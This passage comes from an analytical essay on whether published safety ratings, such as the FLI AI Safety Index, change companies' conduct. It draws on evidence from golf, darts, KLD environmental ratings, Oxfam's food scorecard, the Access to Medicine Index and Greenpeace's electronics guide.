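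| Contestants | Each one's effort if all are equal | Effort of each weaker contestant facing a star | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 11% |
| 3 | 22.2 | 16.0 | 28% |
| 9 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 44% |

Babington and colleagues say that with more than two contestants, the star has to be far enough ahead to reduce the others' effort. Their formula implies, more simply, that anyone with less than an even chance of winning reduces their effort when a rival gets stronger.

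In this model, a star discourages each rival more in a large field than in a small one. The problem with a short table is that a company may have no one close to it in the ranking to compete with, not that one company dominates.

Babington and colleagues also describe Szymanski and Valletti's three-person contest, which has prizes for first and second place. As the strongest contestant becomes unbeatable, the other two behave as if they were competing only with each other for second prize. Similarly, Anthropic's lead need not discourage Mistral, which can still hope to catch DeepSeek. Meta has more reason to be discouraged because the company directly above it is so far ahead.

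### Golfers facing Tiger Woods

Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009) describes the best-known evidence, which was then a working paper by the economist Jennifer Brown. She used results from the PGA Tour, the main American men's golf tour, from 1999 to 2006, when Tiger Woods was far better than anyone else. Woods skipped some tournaments, so Brown could compare how the same golfer played the same course with and without him. She also accounted for the weather and the strength of the other players.

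Golfers played worse when Woods was competing, taking about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over a four-round tournament. The effect was nearly one stroke for players good enough to qualify automatically for every tournament. The scores of weaker players, most of whom had no realistic chance of winning, did not change significantly. The effect disappeared when Woods was in a slump.

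This pattern helps to rule out other explanations. If organisers had made courses harder whenever Woods played, weaker players would have scored worse too. Brown also found no sign that Woods's rivals were taking riskier shots. Some professionals thought they had been trying too hard rather than too little. Brown found no statistically significant evidence that Woods intimidated other players, but scores alone cannot fully show whether a golfer prepared less or tensed up.

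*Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) gives Brown's later estimate that, without the effect, Woods would have earned $48.4 million over those years instead of $54.5 million.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Babington and colleagues repeated Brown's analysis and extended it to women's golf and alpine skiing. In their closest match to her sample, highly ranked players took 0.87 more strokes in the first round when Woods played, compared with 0.60 in Brown's published article. Their estimate fell to 0.68 when they included more tournaments.

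The disagreement is mostly about how certain these figures are. Everyone in a tournament plays the same course in the same conditions, so 100 poor scores on one difficult day are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. When Babington and colleagues allowed for this, the first-round effect in the larger sample was only weakly significant. Over whole tournaments, they estimated an effect of 1.1 to 1.2 strokes, not far from Brown's 1.4, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. They also lacked the television viewing figures that Brown had used. Their golf results weaken her conclusion but don't contradict it.

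The other sports give the theory less support. Annika Sörenstam won 72 tournaments on the main American women's tour, 31 more than her closest rival, Karrie Webb. When she played, her leading rivals took 0.12 more strokes in the first round and 0.57 fewer over the whole tournament, but neither difference was statistically significant. Babington and colleagues also found that racing against Hermann Maier or Lindsey Vonn had no reliable effect on top skiers. Lower-ranked men were more likely to finish the downhill when Maier raced. He may have inspired them, but their times tended to be slower, so they may have skied more cautiously.

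### Favourites and underdogs in darts

Darts gives a cleaner test because opponents take turns and cannot interfere with each other's throws. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 professional matches played by more than 400 players between 2010 and 2020. They measured ability by a player's average score over the previous two years. The draw assigns opponents partly at random, so a player can face an opponent of similar ability in one tournament and a much stronger one in another.

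The darts study covers the first nine darts of each leg (one game within a match), when players try to score as many points as possible. Underdogs averaged 97.6 points per three darts and favourites 102.3. When the favourite's advantage in ability was about five percentage points larger, the underdog scored about 0.75 points less. The effect appeared even at moderate differences in ability, so it does not require an opponent as dominant as Tiger Woods.

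Brox and Goller found that favourites scored slightly more against weaker opponents, by roughly 0.3 points for the same increase in the gap. Theory predicts instead that favourites will relax too, because an easy opponent doesn't require full effort. Brox and Goller suggest that favourites may choke under the pressure of a close match or particularly dread losing to someone much weaker. Underdogs played better when they had the head start of throwing first, and favourites did not play worse.

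If AI developers behaved like darts players, a wide gap would discourage the trailing company without making the leader complacent. The darts study is the stronger evidence for discouragement because it doesn't depend on one exceptional athlete.

### From athletes to companies

Brown's explanation could apply to companies because it does not rely on a golfer's feelings. Practice takes time and energy, and it brings in less when Woods will probably win anyway. A company's managers can make the same calculation about hiring safety researchers.

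The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI developers. In golf it was one stroke, less than 1% of a player's total over four rounds, and in darts it was 0.75 points, less than 1% of an underdog's average. But professional athletes already train near their limit and have little effort to withdraw. A developer can choose between a large safety team and none, so discouragement could make a far bigger difference.

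Athletes also know what they are competing for. On the PGA Tour, the winner gets 18% of the prize money and the runner-up 10.8%. But nobody knows what first place in the FLI Index is worth. If an executive thinks it is worth nothing, the company was never competing for it, so a large gap cannot discourage the company.

A gap in FLI scores also differs from a gap in ability. A darts player who has scored poorly for two years probably cannot improve quickly. Meta, however, has the money and engineers to do much more safety work. Its low score may reflect its priorities more than its abilities, so it may be better able to catch up than the score suggests.

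Babington and colleagues left out sports such as figure skating because judges' marks are an unreliable measure of performance. FLI's grades depend entirely on judges, so a company may doubt that better work will earn a better grade.

Evidence from businesses is mixed. Brox and Goller cite a study of sales departments by Chan, Li and Pierce. Differences in ability harmed performance when the firm paid workers individually, but improved it when the firm paid them as a team. Competing developers are more like the individually paid workers. Brox and Goller also cite Ammann, Horsch and Oesch, who found that a sudden change in a chief executive's status encouraged competitors to perform better. Competition between chief executives is closer to competition between AI developers than golf is, and the effect there was the opposite of the one in golf.

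### Too few companies for a statistical test

Researchers could test whether league tables drive competition by checking whether AI developers' grades rise, but with so few companies even a striking result might be chance. Eight companies appeared in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's Index. Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same. If each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of at most one rise in five changes is 6 in 32, or 19%, so these results are not evidence that the Index makes companies worse.

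Even if all five changes had been rises, the result would not have met the usual standard for ruling out chance. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of all five changes going in the same direction would be 2 in 32, or about 6%, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats the companies as independent. The same panel grades them all, they react to the same news, and they copy one another, so their scores can rise or fall together. FLI has also published only four editions, which allow three comparisons between one edition and the next.

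If all eight grades had risen, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the Index would be only one possible cause. Five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the July 2026 edition, and FLI noted that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching. A company that improves its framework to comply with a law will tend to get a better grade.

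Brown could separate Woods's influence from other causes because Woods missed some tournaments. Researchers have no similar comparison for the Index, since FLI deliberately grades the most prominent developers. They could compare those companies with developers that narrowly missed selection, but there would be only a few, and they would probably have less money and public attention. The ungraded developers can also read the Index and act on it.

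The history of a particular decision could be more informative than the average grade. Suppose a company published a whistleblowing policy soon after FLI criticised it for having none, and internal e-mails showed that managers acted because of the grade. That would be good evidence that the Index influenced that company, but it would not show how often this happens.

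## Which companies respond to ratings: the top, the middle or the bottom?

Nine AI developers are too few for a statistical test, but raters in other industries have covered hundreds of companies at once, enough for researchers to study which ones change after a rating comes out. A natural guess is that companies in the middle respond most, because they can hope to rise and fear falling, while the leaders already have the standing they want and the stragglers have given up or never cared. The discouragement effect supports the guess about stragglers.

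Much of the evidence concerns KLD Research & Analytics, an American firm that began rating companies' social and environmental conduct for investors in the early 1990s. Its analysts noted environmental strengths, such as recycling, and concerns, such as hazardous waste. They did not rank the companies, so the ratings resemble absolute grades.

### Poorly rated polluters

KLD at first rated mainly the companies in the S&P 500 share index. In 2001 it added the thousand largest American public companies, and in 2003 about two thousand smaller ones. The added companies had not asked for a rating, and KLD had not picked them for their environmental records, so researchers could compare them with companies that stayed unrated, almost as in an experiment.

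Chatterji and Toffel made this comparison for 653 companies between 1999 and 2004 in *Shamed and Able* (2007), and published the finished study as *How firms respond to being rated* (2010). They counted a rating as poor if KLD listed at least one environmental concern and no strengths. For each group of newly rated companies, they measured the change in toxic emissions after the first rating and subtracted the change at unrated companies over the same years, to remove the effect of anything that affected both alike, such as a new technology.

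Poorly rated companies cut their emissions by 0.64 log points more than unrated companies did, a relative reduction of about 47%. Regulators also penalised them at only 57% of the rate expected from the unrated companies' record. Companies with better first ratings improved less on both measures.

The improvement came from companies that could cut emissions cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel split each industry in half by how much companies emitted per dollar of revenue before the ratings began. In the dirtier half, emissions at poorly rated companies fell by about 52% relative to those at unrated companies. In the cleaner half, they found no reliable effect from any rating. A wasteful company can often start with changes that cost little or save money. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, give the example of an electronics firm that reduced its lead emissions by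 replacing its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18.

This fits poorly with the idea that ratings mainly influence companies in the middle, because the companies that responded most had both a bad rating and a bad record. It also suggests that companies at the bottom of the FLI Index might respond. Mistral or DeepSeek could write a whistleblowing policy much more easily than Anthropic could restore its pause pledge.

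Large investors paid attention to KLD's ratings, and 15 of the world's 25 largest institutional fund managers used its research. When KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006 over labour and environmental practices, the pension fund TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of the company's shares. An AI developer that could make an improvement cheaply would still need a reason to do so, such as the risk that investors will sell their shares.

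Chatterji and Toffel could not tell whether the improvements lasted, because their data end in 2004. They also could not rule out that companies were reacting to some other pressure that arrived at the same time as the ratings.

### Companies with rated rivals

Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion of KLD's coverage to ask whether a company also reacts when KLD rates its competitors. Their sample had 252 companies and 854 yearly observations from 2000 to 2004. They identified each company's competitors by comparing product descriptions in annual filings, then calculated what share of those competitors KLD had rated the year before.

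Each one-point increase in the percentage of a company's rivals that were rated was associated with about 6.6% lower emissions. Taken literally, this means a ten-point increase would roughly halve a company's emissions (1 − e^−0.68 = 0.49), which is hard to believe. Some companies reported no emissions in some years, and a drop from a few hundred pounds to zero is very large on a logarithmic scale, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

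The response depended on the company's own rating and on its industry:

| Company's own rating | More competitive industry | Less competitive industry | More regulated industry | Less regulated industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Cut emissions | No clear response | Cut emissions | No clear response |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions |
| Unrated | No clear response | No clear response | Cut emissions | No clear response |

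The second row is the best evidence in any of the KLD studies that companies in the middle respond to ratings. Most of the companies in that row were neutral, meaning that KLD had listed neither strengths nor concerns for them. Neutral companies are the closest thing to a middle tier in KLD's system, and they made up about 59% of the rated companies in 2001 and 74% in 2004. The group in the second row responded in every kind of industry, while poorly rated companies responded only under pressure from competition or regulation.

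The support is weaker than it looks because Sharkey and Bromley did not separate companies with neutral ratings from those with good ones, and the well-rated companies may account for some of the response. A neutral rating may also mean only that KLD's analysts found no information.

The two studies also differ on the direct effect of a rating. Chatterji and Toffel found the larger response among poorly rated companies. In Sharkey and Bromley's simplest comparison, better-rated companies cut emissions by an estimated 2.58 log points relative to unrated companies, and poorly rated companies by 1.79. The difference is within the margin of error, so it does not reverse the earlier finding, but it makes it less certain that poorly rated companies respond more.

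The table's first row matters most for AI developers. Sharkey and Bromley measured competition by how widely sales were spread among companies, so an industry with a few dominant sellers counted as less competitive. General-purpose AI would probably count as less competitive too, and in such industries poorly rated companies did not react to their rivals' ratings. Regulation could make up for this. Sharkey told Chicago Booth Review (2015) that ratings seem to work best alongside regulation and market forces, and in their study Sharkey and Bromley describe ratings and regulation as complements.

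KLD could make a company more attentive by rating more of its rivals. FLI has little room to do the same because it already grades most of the rivals that a leading developer worries about.

### Generous companies that gave less

Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos, of Brigham Young University's business school, studied an earlier set of KLD ratings and found that companies rated as generous responded by giving less to charity. KLD gave a company this rating if it donated at least 1.5% of its pretax profits. One of KLD's founders had hoped that companies below that threshold would give more to earn the label.

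Companies above the cutoff for a favorable rating cut their giving by about 25%, from just over 2% of profits on average to about 1.5%, while those below it showed no response, Lewis and Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). The sample was 379 companies from the 1990s (BYU Marriott, 2022).

Lewis and Carlos think that managers were embarrassed by the praise. The prevailing view at the time was that a company existed to make money for its shareholders, so investors could take an award for generosity as a sign that the company was giving their money away. Financial analysts and large investors did eventually mark down companies with favourable ratings, which suggests that the managers had anticipated their reaction correctly. A simpler explanation may also be that some companies learned where KLD's pass mark was and stopped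 paying for more than they needed to meet it, which would fit with the average settling close to that mark.

Either explanation would worry a publisher of safety grades. If investors think safety work causes delay, a high grade could make a developer's managers more cautious about spending on it. If the grade has a comfortable pass mark, a developer above it can save money by letting its grade fall towards it. BYU Marriott reports that Lewis and Carlos do not expect to find the same drop in charitable giving today, because opinion about companies' duties has changed. But they expect similar surprises wherever the public disagrees about whether the rated behaviour is good, and people disagree about how much caution AI needs.

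### Why some companies at the bottom do nothing

Chatterji and Toffel found that the worst performers improved, but Lewis and Carlos found that less generous companies ignored their rating. Studies of business schools and law schools found that low-ranked schools attacked the ranking instead of trying to climb it.

Rowley, Shipilov and Greve (2017), in *Board reform versus profits*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They studied Canada's leading ranking of corporate governance, which includes how a company runs its board. Companies with a poor rating and poor profits were the least likely to adopt the practices the ranking rewarded. Rowley and colleagues argue that managers deal with goals in order of priority, starting with profit. A manager who is missing a profit target has little attention left for an outsider's target, particularly if it is unclear whether meeting it would help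 the business.

Companies at the bottom of a table differ in whether they can afford to respond. A rich developer with a D could assign fifty engineers to the problem at little cost relative to its budget. A developer that is losing customers to a better model may treat the same grade as a distraction, and public criticism could even make its managers more opposed to the practices it lacks.

### Middle-status conformity

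The best-known theory about the middle of a hierarchy is that those who occupy it are the most likely to do what their audience expects. Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman, who revived the theory in 2001, reasoned that those at the top feel secure enough to break convention, while those at the bottom have little to gain by following it. Those in the middle have a position worth protecting and could easily lose it.

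Stanford GSB (2001) describes two tests. The first followed 516 Silicon Valley law firms over 50 years to see which took up family law, a field that corporate lawyers considered less prestigious. Firms at the top and bottom were the most willing. The second looked at stock analysts in 1996, when fewer than 5% of recommendations told investors to sell. Analysts avoided sell recommendations because they angered the companies that analysts relied on for information. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to make them.

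These tests concern whether people break with convention, not whether they improve after a bad grade. The theory predicts that the middle will respond most only if the rated practice is already normal. A developer in the middle of the table might publish a safety framework because most of its rivals have one, but it would be the least likely to delay a profitable release while everyone else was going ahead. Zuckerman concluded that change is most likely to start at the bottom of a hierarchy and least likely in the middle.

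Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019) also point out, in *Middle-status conformity revisited*, that Phillips and Zuckerman limited the theory to a "rather narrow range of contexts". The hierarchy must be stable enough for those at the top to feel safe, but those in the middle must still be able to fall, and those at the bottom must have another audience to turn to. FLI has published only four editions of its ranking, so even Anthropic may not feel secure in first place. The condition about another audience seems easier to meet, since a low-graded developer may have plenty of customers who have never heard of the Index.

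Later tests of the theory have given mixed results. Durand and Kremp's *Classical Deviation* found support for it in the concert programmes of major American orchestras between 1879 and 1969. Prato and colleagues studied American orchestras from 1918 to 1969 and separated the conductors by origin, because audiences of the time especially admired German and Austrian conductors. Among German and Austrian conductors, those in the middle of the hierarchy conformed most, as the theory predicts, but among all other conductors, those in the middle conformed least.

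Even companies at the top have limited freedom. In *Betrayal as Market Barrier*, Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman studied prestigious corporate law firms in Boston. These firms could take on family law without offending anyone important, but they avoided personal injury cases on behalf of individuals because their corporate clients would have seen that work as a betrayal. A leading AI developer may likewise be free to publish more than its rivals but not to support a law that its largest investors oppose.

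### Companies near a cut-off

Grade cut-offs are a stronger reason to expect companies in the middle to respond. When a publisher turns scores into a few grades, a small improvement can lift a company just below a boundary by a whole grade, but it won't change the grade of a company far from any boundary.

In *Navigating the Notches*, Mayo (2021) studied about 9,000 charities rated by Charity Navigator, a website that helps American donors choose where to give. She found that grades with boundaries change some charities' behavior more than a continuous score would, but affect fewer charities. Charities responded by reporting lower spending on fundraising and administration. The response was equivalent to halving administrative spending while leaving fundraising unchanged. Part of it came from charities relabelling or misreporting their expenses rather than spending less.

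Barely making a list can also hurt a company. Lewis and Carlos compared companies that barely made an annual list of the 100 Best Corporate Citizens with companies that barely missed it. Companies just above and below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a difference between them is probably due to the list. According to BYU Marriott's *Not making a top 100 corporate ranking is better than just making the cut* (2019), those that just made the list lost 1.3% of their market value on the day it was announced, relative to those that just missed. The study measured investors' reactions, not what the companies did next, but the loss gives managers near the cut-off a reason to care which side they fall on.

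A cut-off can lie anywhere in a table, so a company near one is not necessarily in the middle. Vashevko's *Does the Middle Conform or Compete?* models which producers take risks to innovate, with the position of the cut-off as a central factor. The result depends on whether the cut-off is fixed, as in accreditation, or moves with the quality of competitors, as in a ranking. Under different conditions in the model, the risk-takers are the best producers, those near the cut-off, both groups or nobody.

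### Two ways that movement can mislead

A count of the companies that changed tier will tend to show the most movement in the middle, even if the ratings have no effect, because companies there can move up or down, while those in the top and bottom tiers can move in only one direction.

Suppose a publisher sorts 100 companies into five tiers of 20. Each year, by chance alone, a fifth of the companies in each tier move up and a fifth move down, except that none can rise from the top tier or fall from the bottom one.

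| Tier | Companies that rise | Companies that fall | Total that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 (bottom) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The three middle tiers hold 60% of the companies but account for 24 of the 32 moves, or 75%. A company in these tiers is twice as likely to move as one at either end. The illusion that the middle is more responsive disappears if one counts only rises and leaves out the top tier, because one company in five rises in each remaining tier.

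The second problem, regression to the mean, has the opposite effect and makes the extremes look responsive. A very low score is often partly bad luck, such as a harsh reviewer or a document the staff missed. That bad luck is unlikely to recur in full, so the next score will probably be higher even if the company changes nothing.

If 100 companies all deserve a score of 50, chance might lower 25 of their scores to 40, raise another 25 to 60 and leave the rest at 50. If chance affects the next year's scores independently, each group would then average 50. The companies that had scored 40 would seem to have improved by an average of 10 points, and those that had scored 60 would seem to have slipped by 10. No company would have changed, but an observer might conclude that criticism makes companies improve and praise makes them complacent.

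That false conclusion looks much like the combined findings of Chatterji and Toffel and of Lewis and Carlos, so it matters how each pair dealt with the problem. Lewis and Carlos showed that the gap in giving between the two groups had persisted for many years before KLD published its ratings, so it didn't come from one unusually generous year. Chatterji and Toffel compared dirty companies that received a poor rating with dirty companies that received none. Drift should have lowered emissions in both groups, but the rated group's emissions fell much further. They also checked that emissions had followed similar trends in the two years before the ratings expanded. Some drift could remain if KLD's analysts gave poor ratings to companies that were having an especially bad year, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of about half.

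FLI's scores are open to the same drift. If the average and spread of the scores stay the same, a company's expected next score is

average + r × (current score − average),

where r is the correlation between one edition's scores and the next. The nine scores of July 2026 average 1.27. If r were 0.9, which would mean very consistent grading, Anthropic's expected score would still fall from 2.66 to 2.52 and Mistral's would rise from 0.33 to 0.42, without either company doing anything different. Anthropic's drop of 0.14 would cancel most of the gain from raising one domain by a full letter grade.

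### The middle of a table of nine

In the KLD studies, the largest well-documented improvement came from poorly rated polluters, and the clearest decline came from companies rated generous. Neutral companies may have responded too, but nobody separated them from the good ones. This evidence doesn't support a general rule that ratings mainly move the middle. It better fits the narrower claim that a company anywhere in a table tends to improve when it can get a better grade cheaply, someone it depends on cares about the grade, and no more urgent goal gets in the way.

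In July 2026, the developers closest to a higher overall grade were at the top and toward the bottom of FLI's table. OpenAI, in second place, was 0.02 points short of a C+. Anthropic, in first, was 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI, in seventh, was 0.05 short of a D-. Each could have closed the gap by improving one domain by about one step, such as from C to C+. Meta, in fourth place, needed another 0.38 for a C-, and no company was further from its next grade.

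It is unclear which company is in the middle. Z.ai ranks fifth of nine, but its score of 0.88 is well below the average of 1.27, which three high scores pull up. Meta's 1.32 is closest to the average. The middle third consists of Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have little in common besides their position.

A test based on three companies would also be very weak. If three of the nine companies improved for reasons unrelated to their position, the chance that at least two of them came from the middle third would be 19 in 84, or 23%. The result would be surprising only if all three did, which has a chance of 1 in 84. So Meta's rise in 2026 cannot show that companies in the middle respond to ratings, nor can xAI's fall show that those at the bottom give up.

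## What happened in other industries with few rated companies?

FLI has graded AI developers only four times, but other organisations have rated nearly as few companies for much longer. Oxfam scored ten food and drink companies, and Greenpeace scored a slightly longer list of electronics makers. The Access to Medicine Foundation still scores 20 drug companies, and GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, scores six social media platforms.

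Unlike the large studies of KLD's ratings, these cases have no unrated companies for comparison, so they cannot show what would have happened without the table. But they do follow a few famous companies through years of public grading. They probably make league tables look slightly more effective than they are, because people remember the prominent tables rather than those that nobody read.

### Ten food companies and 700,000 complaints

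In February 2013 the anti-poverty charity Oxfam launched Behind the Brands, a scorecard for Nestlé, Unilever, Coca-Cola, PepsiCo, Mars, Mondelez, Danone, Kellogg's, General Mills and Associated British Foods. It scored their policies on issues such as land rights, women, farm workers and climate. According to the Ethical Trading Initiative's *How the Behind the Brands campaign has driven change in corporate policies*, Oxfam used only public information and published its criteria, sources and assessments. An executive could therefore work out how much each improvement would raise the company's score, which is harder with FLI's unweighted indicators.

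The first scores were low, with ABF at 19%, Kellogg's at 23%, and seven of the ten companies at 31% or less. *Big 10 Food Brands Must Walk Their Talk* (Sustainable Brands, 2016) reports that no company was below 36% by April 2016. Oxfam (2016) announced that nine of the ten had improved by at least 10 percent, led by Kellogg's with 30 and Unilever with 26. These are percentage points, since Kellogg's went from 23% to 53%.

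Kellogg's rose from near the bottom to fourth place. ABF gained 17 points but remained one of the weakest performers. Unilever overtook Nestlé at the top after two years.

These scores rated companies' policies, which improved least on workers, according to Land Portal's *Food and beverage industry giants improve policy commitments* (2016). Oxfam wanted the companies to pay enough for commodities to allow a living wage, which would cost far more than a new policy on land.

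Oxfam then spent several years checking whether the companies kept their promises, with some encouraging results. Oxfam America's *Behind the Brands Independent Evaluation on the Implementation of Climate Commitments*, by the consultancy Climate Focus, found that nine of the ten had set emission targets in line with climate science. Mahendru's *Independent Evaluation on the Implementation of Gender and Cocoa Commitments* found that Mars, Mondelez and Nestlé were doing significant work for women cocoa farmers but leaving much of it unpublished. A scorecard that relies on public documents can therefore underrate a company as well as overrate it.

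Further down the supply chain, the companies changed less. Oxfam's *Shining a Spotlight* concluded that they had acted globally but that progress stalled in individual countries. IFAD's *The illusion of choice* describes a study with Notre Dame University that found that implementation was uneven in the main source countries and that improvements for women and small farmers lagged. Oxfam commissioned or took part in most of this work, including Mahendru's evaluation, but its willingness to publish disappointing findings makes the record more credible.

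The scorecard was only one part of the campaign, in which members of the public took more than 700,000 actions to press the companies. Durr's *Oxfam's Behind the Brands Campaign to Change the Food and Beverage Industry* (2023) explains that Oxfam was counting on large brands' fear of losing customers, and that it also recruited investors and negotiated with the companies directly. The Evidence Project's *Oxfam's "Behind the Brands" Campaign* likewise credits a combination of these methods. Oxfam ended the public campaign in 2016, so nobody knows whether a scorecard alone would have kept the scores rising.

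### Twenty drug companies and a moving standard

The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, ranks 20 of the largest research-based drug companies on what they do for patients in low- and middle-income countries. It published its first Access to Medicine Index in 2008 and its tenth in November 2026. Its founder, Wim Leereveld, had worked in pharmaceutical marketing and noticed how closely drug companies watch their competitors.

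Only eight of the 20 companies supplied data for the first edition, but all of them did by 2012. A publisher can evidently win over companies that are sceptical at first, though it took the Foundation four years. By comparison, FLI got survey replies from five of nine AI developers in 2026.

The companies' scores, out of five, are much less encouraging. Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy (2024) list the top score in each of the first eight editions in *Corporate accountability in global health governance*, a critique for the United Nations University. The top score was 4.5 in 2008, fell to 3.29 in 2014 and was back up to 4.06 in 2022. They also found that the bottom score had risen from 1.25 to 1.79. Nearly all of that gain had disappeared by the Access to Medicine Foundation's *Index ranking* for 2026, in which Novartis leads with 3.86 and AbbVie is last with 1.29.

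The same 20 companies appeared in 2022 and 2026, so one can compare their ranks and scores directly. Five of them show how far the two can diverge:

| Company | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novartis | 4th, 3.87 | 1st, 3.86 |
| Roche | 10th, 3.23 | Joint 6th, 3.11 |
| Merck & Co | 18th, 2.15 | 15th, 2.14 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 2nd, 4.03 | 13th, 2.26 |
| AbbVie | 19th, 1.84 | 20th, 1.29 |

Novartis climbed from fourth to first without raising its score. Of the 20 companies, 19 scored lower in 2026 than in 2022, and the average fell from 3.08 to 2.59. Only Boehringer Ingelheim improved, from 2.93 to 3.11.

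Stricter marking probably explains some of the fall in scores, so the fall doesn't show that nearly every drug company got worse. The Access to Medicine Foundation has changed its method repeatedly. It cut the number of indicators from 94 to 31 between 2008 and 2022, and its *20 years of the Index* describes a shift from measuring commitments to measuring what companies deliver. Raising the standard repeatedly gives companies something new to aim for, but it means the scores can't be used to show long-run progress.

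The top of the table changed slowly. GSK, the British drug company, came first in each of the first eight editions, and Novartis has held first place since 2024. GSK (2026) advertised its second place as the continuation of two decades near the top, so it clearly thinks a high rank is worth publicising. The bottom has been stable too. AbbVie, Eli Lilly and Daiichi Sankyo were among the last four in both 2022 and 2026. They may have paid attention to the table, but any embarrassment it caused didn't get them out of the bottom group.

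A company's rank can also change because of what it discloses. In 2010 Gilead rose from fifteenth place to fourth, partly because it told the Foundation more about what it was doing. It ranked sixteenth in 2026.

### Plans, licences and patients

Drug companies now plan for poorer countries much more than they used to. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Pharmaceutical companies are showing what’s possible on access to medicine* reports that 69% of products in late-stage development have an access plan, which sets out before launch how a medicine will reach patients in those countries. That figure has more than tripled since 2018. Open Consultants' *Independent Evaluation of the Access to Medicine Foundation* (2024) reports that eight companies had measurable access targets in 2010 and all 20 had them by 2022.

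Evidence that patients benefited is weaker. A voluntary licence lets other manufacturers make a patented medicine cheaply, so it does more for patients than a plan. But companies agreed only two new licences in the 2024 edition, down from six in 2022, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pharmaceutical industry’s medicine access efforts stall in poor nations, watchdog finds*. Milsom and colleagues note that the share of products with a fair-pricing strategy rose only from 33% in 2014 to 43% in 2018, and most of those strategies did not fully meet the Foundation's criteria. Most companies say they are reaching more patients, but the Foundation finds their reports too vague to judge the effect.

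Three evaluations reach different conclusions about how much credit the Access to Medicine Index deserves. For one of them, the consultancy Technopolis interviewed drug companies and outsiders and studied five companies in depth; the Access to Medicine Foundation's *How the Access to Medicine Index inspires stronger action by pharma companies* (2016) summarises the results. Senior managers at several companies seemed to want to improve their rank or keep a high one, and an unexpectedly low rank had sometimes been a "wake-up call". But the companies insisted that they wanted to do better in absolute terms, not to beat one another. The clearest effect Technopolis found was that companies learned from the Index, which gave them a list of possible measures and examples from their rivals.

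The companies' denial deserves some skepticism, because a manager is unlikely to tell an interviewer that the company helps poor patients in order to outrank Pfizer. But the managers had no obvious reason to invent the wake-up calls.

The Foundation hired Open Consultants, who interviewed more than 80 of its stakeholders in 2024 and found that 90% thought it had contributed significantly to access. That figure is not surprising, given that the interviewees were the Foundation's own stakeholders. The consultants also calculated a return of $57 for every dollar invested in the Foundation. This assumes that six companies will meet their targets for five types of product, reaching 808 million patients and averting 2.6 million deaths by 2030.

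Milsom and colleagues, writing in the same month, were far more critical. They found no evaluation that had measured the Index's effect on access to medicines, and the Foundation does not score prices or affordability directly. Some of its standards were also very easy to meet; for instance, a company could earn full marks for licensing by issuing a single non-exclusive licence. When many companies scored badly on an indicator, the Foundation tended to change or remove it, but it did not seem to do the same when many scored well.

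Their most serious objection is that a favorable table could weaken the case for regulation by giving the impression that the industry is already improving. They offer this as a possibility and do not show that any government held back from regulating because of the Index. The Foundation declined their invitation to comment.

Even the favourable evaluators accepted that they couldn't easily separate the Index's effect from other influences. Governments, campaigners and nonprofit drug-development partnerships were pressing the same companies over the same period.

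### Nineteen editions for electronics makers

Greenpeace published its Guide to Greener Electronics regularly from 2006 to 2012 and then once more in 2017, according to Toner Buzz's *Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics*. Greenpeace rated 15 companies in 2011 and 17 in the nineteenth and last edition.

In 2011 Hewlett-Packard took first place in Greenpeace's Guide to Greener Electronics from Nokia, which had held it for more than three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Hewlett-Packard tops Greenpeace Guide to Greener Electronics* (2011) reports that Nokia cut its carbon emissions by 18% in 2010, against a goal of 50%. Ranking first had not been enough to make Nokia meet its own target. Apple came fourth, and Research In Motion, which made the BlackBerry, came last.

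The average grade in 2017 was D+, according to MacDailyNews' *Greenpeace gives Apple a B grade in its Guide to Greener Electronics* (2017). Fairphone, a small company that makes repairable phones, got the highest grade, a B, followed by Apple with a B-. Samsung got a D- and Amazon an F. Greenpeace thought only Fairphone and Apple had made significant progress, according to DW's *Apple, Fairphone pass Greenpeace test* (2017).

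Greenpeace changed the companies and the grading over the years, so the Guide's scores don't show a clear trend. Apple's record is the easiest to follow. By 2011 it was making products without PVC and brominated flame retardants, chemicals that campaigners wanted out of electronics, and in 2017 Greenpeace praised its use of renewable energy. But AppleInsider's *Greenpeace lauds Apple renewable energy efforts, decries 'right to repair' stance* (2017) reports that Apple was also opposing "right to repair" laws. Easier repairs could mean fewer sales of new phones, so Apple had a commercial reason to resist this change while improving in other areas.

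Samsung shows that a league table may do little when improvement is expensive. Circuits Assembly's *Greenpeace average green grade is D* reports that Samsung used more than 16,000 gigawatt-hours of energy in 2016 and got 1% of it from renewable sources. By then, Greenpeace had been publishing the Guide for a decade. Samsung makes a large share of the world's phones and displays in its own factories, so switching to clean energy would have meant changing how it powered those factories.

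Even the removal of hazardous chemicals is hard to credit to Greenpeace alone, because European Union law had restricted some brominated flame retardants in electronics since 2006, the year the Guide began. The judgements of progress also come mainly from Greenpeace, with journalists repeating them. A group campaigning for more action has little incentive to say that companies have done enough.

### Social media platforms that changed course

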